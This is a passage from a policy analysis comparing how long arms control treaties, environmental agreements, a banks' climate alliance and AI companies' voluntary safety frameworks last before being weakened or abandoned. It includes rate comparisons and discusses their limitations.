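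The countries still in the Mine Ban Treaty could do little except complain about the withdrawals. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, they expressed "regret" at their December 2025 meeting. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that word was too weak.

A withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty would not take effect while Ukraine is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners, finds that Ukraine has both made and used anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed mines dropped from drones. Ukraine is still legally bound by the treaty, but the treaty no longer affects its conduct. It is understandable that a country under invasion would do this, but the drafters wrote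 the rule on wartime withdrawal for countries in that situation.

It is too early to measure how much harm the withdrawals have done, because the first three took effect only in the last week of 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured that year, the most since 2020, but the highest casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the convention. Lebanon has joined since the withdrawals, and the convention now has 162 parties, down from 166 before them.

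The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet for years it behaved much like a member. Abramson notes that it made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets commanders deploy mines anywhere in the world, as long as the mines disarm themselves. A memo was enough to reverse the earlier policy, and the United States did not have to give other states notice.

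### SALT II and the Iran deal

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and later to 2,250, with lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. As with the ABM Treaty, each country would check the other by satellite. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked the senators to put off the vote, and they never held it.

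Each government nevertheless said it would keep to the main limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had attacked the treaty as a candidate but continued the policy as president, and the United States dismantled a missile submarine in 1985 to stay under a ceiling. The Soviet Union never made the reduction to 2,250. Reagan also accused it of testing a second new type of missile where the treaty allowed one, and of encoding test signals that American monitors needed. He announced in May 1986 that the United States would stop following the SALT limits, and it exceeded one that November by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

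If the Senate had approved SALT II, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. The United States and the Soviet Union never ratified it, but they observed most of its terms beyond that date.

The Iran nuclear deal was much shorter-lived. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to keep its uranium at low enrichment, hold no more than 300 kilograms of it and run far fewer centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. In return the others lifted sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency got continuous access to enrichment sites, which is much stricter monitoring than most ratified arms treaties provide. The State Department described the deal as a set of unsigned political commitments, although a UN Security Council resolution endorsed it.

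The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a procedure for disputes but no withdrawal clause. On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States would no longer take part. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that it did not cover Iran's missiles, and that Iran supported armed groups abroad. He did not need to show a breach, and inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. American sanctions returned in stages over six months.

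Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them one at a time. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, though the agreed limit was 3.67%. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, but in 2025 they triggered the return of UN sanctions. Strict verification worked but did not save the agreement, because the United States had never based its case for leaving on Iranian cheating.

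### The moratoria on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996 and has 179 ratifications, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

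The largest nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and the United States in September 1992. Britain, France and China had stopped by the end of July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. There have been fewer than 12 test explosions in the past three decades, compared with some 2,000 in the five decades before.

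Earlier test moratoria were brief. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States two weeks later. The Soviet Union began another moratorium in 1985 but ended it after about eighteen months because the United States went on testing. The current moratorium has lasted longer, so judging by it alone would make informal restraint look more reliable than a list of all the test moratoria would.

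The moratorium on nuclear testing has probably lasted in large part because of circumstances. Congress halted American tests by law in 1992 and restricted them afterwards, so the American pause was not purely voluntary at first. The United States had already carried out over a thousand tests, many more than China, and its rivals would have more to learn if everyone resumed. It also spends billions of dollars a year on simulations and experiments that keep its weapons reliable without a nuclear explosion. Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* explains that the test ban treaty, though not in force, has produced a worldwide network of stations that can detect tests. The treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it takes effect, so very small explosions remain in dispute.

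The moratorium is now under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so some people thought he meant missiles. The energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin warned that Russia would test if the United States did, and told officials to get the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya ready in case.

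Neither country appears to have carried out a full nuclear test since then. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia was still observing its moratorium but called Trump's instruction a direct threat to it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) says the American position has put the voluntary moratorium in question.

### Who can take a country out

The American Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't mention how to end one. Bush left the ABM treaty and Trump left the INF treaty without a vote in Congress. They relied on a precedent from 1978, when Carter gave notice to end a defence treaty with Taiwan and Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without deciding whether Carter could end the treaty on his own. Four justices considered it a political question that courts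 should leave alone, and a fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. When 32 members of the House challenged the ABM withdrawal, a federal judge dismissed that case too.

Congress has tried to delay or restrict presidents' withdrawal from treaties. A 2019 law required the executive branch to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that Congress had no power to impose the delay. A law of December 2023 forbids a president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

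All five states that left the Ottawa Convention held parliamentary votes first, and Finland's passed 157 to 18. Russia's parliament passed laws to suspend New START and to revoke ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, though it rarely refuses Putin anything. The process is most lopsided in the United States, where joining a treaty requires the votes of 67 senators but the president can withdraw alone. Leaving the INF Treaty was politically not much harder for the president than leaving the unratified Iran deal.

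The formal exits were lawful under the treaties' own clauses. Under a "supreme interests" clause, each government judges its own interests, so no other party could overrule Bush. The suspensions are harder to justify, because New START and the Ottawa Convention make no provision for them. The INF Treaty suspensions had a better basis in the general law on material breach, at least on the American side, if the charge against Russia was true.

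### How long each one lasted

| Agreement | Form | Duration | Violation before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Ratified | 29 years 8 months | Soviet radar, which Moscow admitted and removed |
| INF Treaty | Ratified | 31 years 2 months | Alleged Russian missile, at least five years before the US exit |
| New START | Ratified, fixed term | 15 years | Russian refusal of inspections, three and a half years before expiry |
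| Ottawa Convention | Ratified | In force since 1999; the five states left after about 13 to 22 years | Ukraine, which is still a party |
| SALT II | Signed, never ratified | About 7 years | Alleged Soviet missile type and encoded signals |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | Under 3 years for the US | None that inspectors found before the US exit; Iran exceeded limits a year later |
| US and Russian test moratoria | Unilateral restraint | 34 and 36 years since the last tests | Alleged small tests, which Russia denies |

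The ratified treaties usually lasted longer than the unratified ones, but the gap narrows if duration is measured only until conduct changed. On the American account, the INF Treaty worked for perhaps twenty years, and inspections under New START lasted only nine. Both periods are still longer than those for SALT II and the Iran deal. However, the moratoria have outlasted every ratified treaty in the table. With so few cases, the comparison depends heavily on whether one counts the moratoria as a single exception or as several countries' separate decisions.

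It is also unclear whether ratification caused the ratified agreements to last longer. Carter could not get SALT II through the Senate, and President Barack Obama had no realistic prospect of 67 votes for the Iran deal. Powerful opponents kept both agreements in a weaker, unratified form and also made them likely to fail, which is a selection effect. If the Senate had ratified the Iran deal with a standard withdrawal clause, Trump could have given notice in May 2018 and withdrawn by November.

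The notice periods do not seem to have prevented any withdrawals. Bush, Trump and the five governments that left the Ottawa Convention all let their notices run to the end, and in 2019 Russia did not use the six months to give up the missile that Washington had complained about. Inspecting for violations and correcting them did more. The only clear case of a government correcting a major violation is the Krasnoyarsk radar, and that correction took six years of argument within a treaty that both sides still wanted.

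## Ozone and climate treaties, and the banks' net-zero pledge

Most of the nuclear treaties had only two parties, so when one left, the treaty ended. The main environmental treaties have nearly 200 parties and can survive the loss of a large one. Commitments in this field range from binding to voluntary. The Montreal Protocol sets binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten them by a vote. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for greenhouse gases. The Paris Agreement obliges states to have targets but lets them choose the level. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was voluntary, and a bank could leave with immediate effect. Montreal has never lost a party, while the alliance closed after four and a half years. But the four agreements also differed greatly in what they cost their members, so binding law may not fully explain why Montreal lasted longer.

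### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and destroy ozone there. Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. At first it required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 2009 it had become the first treaty ratified by every member of the United Nations, and it now has 198 parties. According to projections in the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

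States had a strong commercial reason to join. Under *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, each party had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. The parties also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, and any party that didn't object to the list had to stop importing those products from non-parties. A state outside the treaty can escape the bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has supplied the data. The bans therefore penalize continued use of the chemicals rather than refusal to sign. Duncan Brack, who studied these rules, found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to attract members or to stop CFC production moving to non-parties.

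The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer parties, covered their extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. China and India had both held out for financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to set up the fund, so the money probably mattered at least as much to them as the trade bans.

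### Changing the limits without a new ratification

A state can normally refuse an amendment and stay under the old text, but the Montreal Protocol has a way around this for chemicals that it already covers, known as adjustment. UNEP reproduces the current rules, which work as follows:

1. At least every four years, the parties review the limits, using reports from expert panels on the science, the available technology and the economics.
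2. A party proposes a new limit or date, and the treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, but only if it has the support of a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
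4. The UN Secretary-General notifies every party of the decision.
5. Six months later, unless the decision says otherwise, the adjustment binds all the parties, including those that voted against it. No state has to ratify it.

The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records a typical case. The parties adopted adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for all parties eight months later, on 5 August 1996.

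A state that objects can still leave the protocol on a year's notice, but it would then face the trade bans. Each state also accepts the adjustment procedure when it ratifies the treaty, so it has consented in advance to some later changes. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment rather than an adjustment. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1997 meeting. The trade rules put pressure on states to ratify amendments too, because a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted.

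Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have mostly made it stricter. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. The third edition of the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* printed the 1992 adjustments in place of the original wording. The protocol would count as short-lived if durability meant unchanged text, even though each of these changes strengthened the parties' obligations.

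The procedure doesn't guarantee that direction. The parties may decide on the "scope, amount and timing" of adjustments, according to the text reproduced by Japan's economy ministry, METI. In 2018 they used an adjustment to allow small uses of one group of ozone-damaging chemicals to continue, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment. But no party can loosen its own limits alone. By contrast, when Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026, it was setting a threshold that it had to meet itself.

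### The CFC-11 that should have been gone

CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, was the treaty's hardest test. All parties were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from minor exemptions, and they reported output close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but its concentration in the air should have kept falling at a predictable rate.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Using decades of measurements from stations around the world and models of how air moves, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. A growing difference in its concentration between the two hemispheres indicated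 a source in the north, and other gases that arrived with the CFC-11 at a station in Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers that summer, and eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. Some said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. In 2019 researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest, because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

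Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and tightened control over the raw materials. In 2021 two further studies found that global emissions in 2019 were back near their level before the increase, and that emissions from eastern China had fallen sharply. This correction came within about two years of the first publication, while the argument over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted six years. However, the illegal production had gone unnoticed for about five years.

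The treaty's own reporting system had not caught the CFC-11 production. Outside scientists did, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. The treaty helped after that because it had already made the production illegal, so other governments did not have to persuade China to accept a new duty.

### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 to cut greenhouse gases. It gave binding targets to 38 developed and formerly communist countries, covering their average emissions from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had none.

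United Nations treaty records show that the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November 1998 but never ratified it. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The United States was therefore never bound to make the cuts it had negotiated. Its absence also delayed the protocol for everyone else, because the treaty could take effect only once the developed countries that had ratified it accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, reaching that share required Russia, which ratified in November 2004. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

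Unlike most environmental treaties, the Kyoto Protocol penalized countries that missed their targets. According to the UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, a country that exceeded its target had to make up the difference in the next period and cut a further 30% of the excess. It also had to submit a plan and lost the right to sell emission allowances. But the parties could assess compliance only after the period had ended, and the extra cuts had little effect on a country that took on no target for the next period.

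Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and fell far behind its target. A new government said in 2006 that it would not implement the protocol, so the commitment had lost much of its effect on Canada's conduct five years before the formal exit. Canada gave one year's notice on 15 December 2011 and ceased to be a party on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) describes what happened in the treaty's compliance committee. In February 2012 the branch that helps countries comply decided to send Canada an early warning. Canada's chief negotiator replied in April that his country would no longer be a party "when compliance is assessed" and that he saw little value in further talks. In July 2013 members of the enforcement branch could not agree on whether to consider the case. A year later the secretariat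 doubted that anyone could penalize a state that had already left.

Environment minister Peter Kent gave two reasons for leaving the Kyoto Protocol, printed in full in *Canada out of Kyoto* (Maclean's). He said that staying would cost C$14 billion, or $1,600 for every Canadian family, and that the protocol did not cover the United States or China, the two largest emitters. Maclean's described the C$14 billion as penalties, but the Globe and Mail, excerpted in SEJ (2011), explained that Kent meant the cost of buying carbon credits abroad, which would have let Canada meet its target late. His complaint about the United States and China resembles the reasoning behind the AI companies' competitor clauses. Kyoto had no such clause, so Canada had to leave openly. The University of Calgary's law blog ABlawg (2011) called withdrawal from an environmental treaty "almost unheard of".

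All 36 countries that fully participated in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it, according to the final data analyzed in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference by buying allowances or credits, which the protocol permitted.

That perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. Together, the countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Shishlov and his colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of this to "hot air", the surplus allowances of countries such as Russia and Ukraine whose industries had collapsed after 1990, the baseline year. Generous accounting rules for forests and land contributed another 0.4 billion. Removing either factor would still leave the group within its limit, but removing both would put it slightly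 over. The record also omits the United States and Canada, which had the hardest targets. Their participation would have reduced the surplus by about 1 billion tonnes a year.

The next round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, needed an amendment that states had to ratify. Governments adopted it in December 2012, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Japan and Russia took no new targets. A procedure like Montreal's adjustments would have put the targets into force in time, but governments would probably not have agreed to let other states decide by vote how much fossil fuel they could burn.

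### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 avoids that difficulty by letting each country set its own target. A party must submit a new target every five years, pursue measures aimed at meeting it and report on progress, but it is not legally bound to reach the target. Each new target should go beyond the last, but no one can reject a weak one, and the committee that oversees compliance is not allowed to impose penalties.

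Even the binding procedures have been hard to enforce. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted their 2035 targets by the deadline of 10 February 2025, though many of the others did so later in the year. The parties had set the exact deadline in a decision separate from the treaty, so a late country could argue that it had not broken the treaty itself. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments happened to have the same deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, and a larger share of them met it.

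Because the Paris Agreement's targets weren't binding, President Obama could join without asking the Senate, which also made it easy for a later president to reverse the decision. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but a party can't give notice during its first three years in the agreement, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice at the earliest. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a party again on 19 February 2021, 107 days after leaving. The required delay had used up nearly all of Trump's term, so his successor could quickly undo the exit.

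The Paris Agreement's three-year wait before a country can give notice of withdrawal did not protect it the second time the United States left, because the three years had already passed. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the formal notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025) is dated a week later. The United States left on 27 January 2026 (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). It has now left twice, and no other country has left. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* counts 194 remaining parties.

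In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which both Kyoto and Paris are based. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN's climate body, called this a step back that could only harm the American economy (UNFCCC, *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, 2026). The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). This exit could last much longer than the departures from Paris. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but Trump gave notice alone, as he had with the INF Treaty.

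### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Forty-three banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any remaining emissions. They had to set interim targets for 2030 and publish their progress each year. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

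Banks began leaving the alliance soon after Trump's election victory in November 2024 (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, and Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America followed before the end of the month. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had left by 7 January, so the alliance lost the six largest American banks within five weeks. Canada's biggest banks left later in January, and several Japanese banks followed in March.

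The alliance then lowered its demands. It had required members to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. In April 2025 it issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Members could now aim for well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. If the change was meant to keep members, it failed, because HSBC, Barclays and UBS all left that summer.

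On 27 August 2025, the alliance's steering group asked the more than 100 remaining banks to vote on replacing membership with published guidelines (UNEP FI, 2025). They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance is still available, but no bank has to promise to follow it.

### What the banks said about leaving

The banks' public explanations were short and mostly commercial:

- Goldman Sachs said that it could meet its goals by itself, and mentioned the rising reporting standards that regulators were imposing.
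- Citigroup said that it would concentrate on a wider financial alliance, which was turning its attention to investment in developing countries.
- Morgan Stanley said that its own commitment to net zero had not changed.
- JPMorgan said that it would work independently in the interests of the firm, its shareholders and its clients, and referred to energy security.
- Barclays, which left in August 2025, said that the alliance no longer had enough members to be useful after most global banks had gone.

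None of these statements gave political pressure as a reason, though the banks had faced plenty of it. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Texas had been reviewing whether banks in the alliance could keep underwriting its public bonds. BlackRock was more open when it left a similar alliance of asset managers in January 2025, saying that membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. That group suspended its activities soon afterwards (ESG Dive, 2025).

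The timing suggests that politics mattered more than the banks admitted. A gradual loss of interest in green lending would not make six competitors leave within five weeks, starting a month after an election. But political and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a bank that loses a state's bond business loses money. Morgan Stanley had also loosened its 2030 lending targets in October 2024, which suggests commercial doubts before the election. Barclays' explanation adds another cause, which is that each departure made membership less useful to the remaining banks.

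In February 2025, two months after leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, Wells Fargo dropped its targets for the emissions it finances, saying that the conditions needed to meet them had not materialised. Other banks that left kept their targets, at least officially.

### What compliance cost

| Agreement | Main cost of staying | Main cost of leaving | Members lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Switching to other chemicals, with aid for poorer states | Trade bans on the chemicals and some products | None |
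| Kyoto Protocol | For Canada, about C$14 billion in credits; for Russia, almost nothing | Loss of trading rights and some criticism | Canada |
| Paris Agreement | Reporting, plus whatever target the state chooses | No penalty in the treaty | The United States, twice |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Setting lending targets and, later, legal and political risk in the United States | Some criticism | The six largest US banks, then many others |

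In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the estimated costs and benefits of Montreal and Kyoto for the United States. The American government had put the cost of Montreal at about $21 billion and its benefits at more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from skin cancers avoided over many decades. Cutting CFCs would have been worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country had acted. For Kyoto, Sunstein cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Both sets of figures depend on how one values distant lives and damage, and later climate research would raise the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. But the gap is so wide that the United States would probably have cut CFCs under a much weaker agreement than Montreal, and would probably have resisted Kyoto's emissions cuts under almost any agreement.

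The CFC-11 episode, which took place under a single treaty, supports this explanation. The foam makers were subject to the same ban as everyone else, and they broke it where the legal substitutes cost more. Stopping them required outside monitoring and local enforcement as well as a binding duty.

Cost explains the Paris exits less well. The United States could have stayed in the agreement at almost no expense by setting a very weak target, yet it left twice. Trump objected to the agreement itself, calling it a "rip off" (quoted in Schonhardt). The banks' case is similar in that membership had become a political liability by late 2024, regardless of how much a bank's climate targets cost.

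The cost of the Montreal Protocol also depended partly on its legal form. When governments signed it in 1987, many uses of CFCs had no cheap substitute. Chemical companies had more reason to develop substitutes once a treaty guaranteed that CFCs would leave the market, and the trade bans meant that competitors in non-party countries could not easily undercut them. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance could not do the same for its members. If the banks had agreed to refuse business with those that left, they would have strengthened the antitrust case lawmakers were already threatening to make.

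## Whether voluntary pledges decay faster than treaties

Every ratified treaty in the table below lasted longer before being formally weakened or losing a party than any AI company's safety framework lasted before being formally weakened or dropped. The five leading companies weakened or replaced their first frameworks within six to sixteen months. The treaties went four to thirty-one years before a party left, suspended its duties or obtained looser terms. These dates leave out quiet violations, which makes the treaties look more durable than they were, because Russia allegedly broke the INF Treaty years before it ended. Durations for commitments still in effect are counted to 30 November 2026.

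| Commitment | Start | First formal weakening or exit | Years | Whose consent | Notice | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company pledges** | | | | | | |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | April 2021 | December 2024, Goldman Sachs leaves | 3.6 | The bank's | None | The bank's own targets |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | None found | 3.4 so far | Each company's | None | Still stands |
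| Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | October 2024, version 2.0 | 1.1 | Its board's | None | Looser testing rules, wider escape clause |
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | April 2025, second version | 1.3 | The company's | None known | Fewer tracked risks, a competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | September 2025, version 3.0 | 1.3 | The company's | None known | Less precise thresholds |
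| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | None found | 2.5 so far | Each company's | None | Still stands |
| Meta's framework | Early 2025 | By April 2026, direction unclear | 1.2 | The company's | None known | A new framework |
| xAI's draft | February 2025 | August 2025, final version | 0.5 | The company's | None known | Optional thresholds |
| **Political commitments** | | | | | | |
| SALT II, unratified | June 1979 | May 1986, US drops the limits | 6.9 | The US president's | None | No agreed limits |
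| US nuclear test moratorium | September 1992 | None | 34.2 so far | The US government's | None | Still stands |
| Iran deal | July 2015 | May 2018, US leaves | 2.8 | The US president's | None | American sanctions |
| **Treaties** | | | | | | |
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002, US leaves | 29.7 | The US president's | 6 months | No limits on missile defence |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019, US leaves | 31.2 | The US president's | 6 months | A Russian promise, since dropped |
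| Montreal Protocol | January 1989 | 2018, parties allow some small uses | About 30 | The other parties' | 6 months | A slightly looser limit |
| Ottawa Convention | March 1999 | December 2025, Baltic states leave | 26.8 | National parliaments' | 6 months | National mine policies |
| Kyoto Protocol | February 2005 | December 2012, Canada leaves | 7.8 | Canada's government's | 1 year | No binding target |
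| New START | February 2011 | February 2023, Russia suspends | 12.0 | Russia's | None | A promise to keep the main limits |
| Paris Agreement | November 2016 | November 2020, US leaves | 4.0 | The US president's | 1 year | US rejoined after 107 days |

The United States stayed in the Paris Agreement for four years, the minimum its withdrawal clause allowed, but Trump announced the exit seven months after the agreement took effect. Canada's government disowned its Kyoto target little more than a year after the protocol came into force. Measured to those announcements, the two countries stood by their treaty commitments no longer than the AI companies stood by their frameworks.

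Only the Montreal change needed the agreement of other parties. One government alone decided each treaty exit in the table, so when a party leaves, the advantage of a treaty over a pledge is mostly that the other parties get advance notice.

The White House and Seoul texts have not changed, while several of the same companies have weakened their own frameworks. One likely reason is that no single company can rewrite a text it shares with fifteen others, but each can revise the framework through which it carries out the shared promise. The survival of the Seoul text is therefore little evidence of how firmly companies are keeping it.

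### Two rates, worked through

The rate is the number of events divided by the total number of years in which an event could have happened, so it can include commitments that nobody has weakened yet. In the table, an event is either a framework revision that contained at least one clear weakening or a state's departure from one of the four ratified arms treaties.

| Commitment | Years in effect | Events |
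|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 3.2 | 5 (versions 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4) |
| OpenAI's framework | 3.0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 2.5 | 1 |
| xAI's framework, including the draft | 1.8 | 1 |
| Meta's framework | 1.8 | 0 (one unclear) |
| **All frameworks** | **12.3** | **8** |
| ABM Treaty | 29.7 | 1 |
| INF Treaty | 31.2 | 1 |
| New START | 15.0 | 0 |
| Ottawa Convention | 27.7 | 5 |
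| **All arms treaties** | **103.6** | **7** |

The frameworks had 8 weakenings in 12.3 years, a rate of 0.65 a year, or about one every eighteen months. The treaties had 7 exits in 103.6 years, a rate of 0.068 a year, or about one every fifteen years. On these figures, the frameworks decay almost ten times as fast.

That ratio is much less reliable than it looks, mainly because it compares changes to individual clauses with withdrawals from whole treaties. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy counts as an event although it loosened only a few clauses, whereas a state that leaves a treaty drops every duty in it. Among the frameworks, the closest equivalent to leaving a treaty is removing a central promise, and the only clear case is Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment. One case in 12.3 years is a rate of 0.08 per year.

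A framework also has only one party, so it should be compared with the total number of years each state spent in a treaty. The three nuclear treaties had two main parties each, which gives two exits in about 152 party-years, a rate of 0.013. The frameworks' rate is still about six times higher, but it is based on a single event in 12.3 years. If such events happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.002 to 0.45, which includes the treaty rate. Adding the Ottawa Convention lowers the combined treaty rate to about one exit per 600 party-years, assuming the convention had 150 parties on average.

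Age also skews the comparison, because the oldest framework is only three years old, while most of the treaty-years come from long-established treaties. It is fairer to compare only the first three years. None of the four arms treaties lost a party in that time, while four of the five companies weakened their first text within sixteen months, though xAI's was only a draft. This is probably the best evidence that the frameworks are less durable than treaties. But SALT II and the banks' alliance, neither of which was legally binding, also show no changes in the table for their first three years, so the AI frameworks have been short-lived even for voluntary commitments.

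The choice of cases distorts both rates. People remember the ABM and INF treaties partly because of how they ended, and three of the four arms treaties lost at least one party, which is far from typical of treaties. The five AI companies are also the most closely watched of the twelve that had frameworks. If the other seven have never weakened theirs, the framework rate falls by roughly half. Leaving out Anthropic, whose weakenings are the easiest to count because it has a public change log, also halves the rate, to 0.33.

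Many of the commitments are also still running, so an average of completed lifespans would leave out the Montreal Protocol and every country that has stayed in the landmine treaty. The rates include the years these commitments have lasted so far, but using them means assuming that a commitment is as likely to end in its third year as in its thirtieth, which is not the case in the larger treaty samples.

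### Thousands of treaties

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first systematic count of how often states leave multilateral treaties, using the records of the United Nations, the International Labour Organization and other bodies. From 1945 to 2004, states gave notice of 1,547 exits and made 32,021 ratifications, about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a party this way. The share was 14% among treaties from the first five years after the war. Older treaties have had more time to lose parties, and some have become obsolete.

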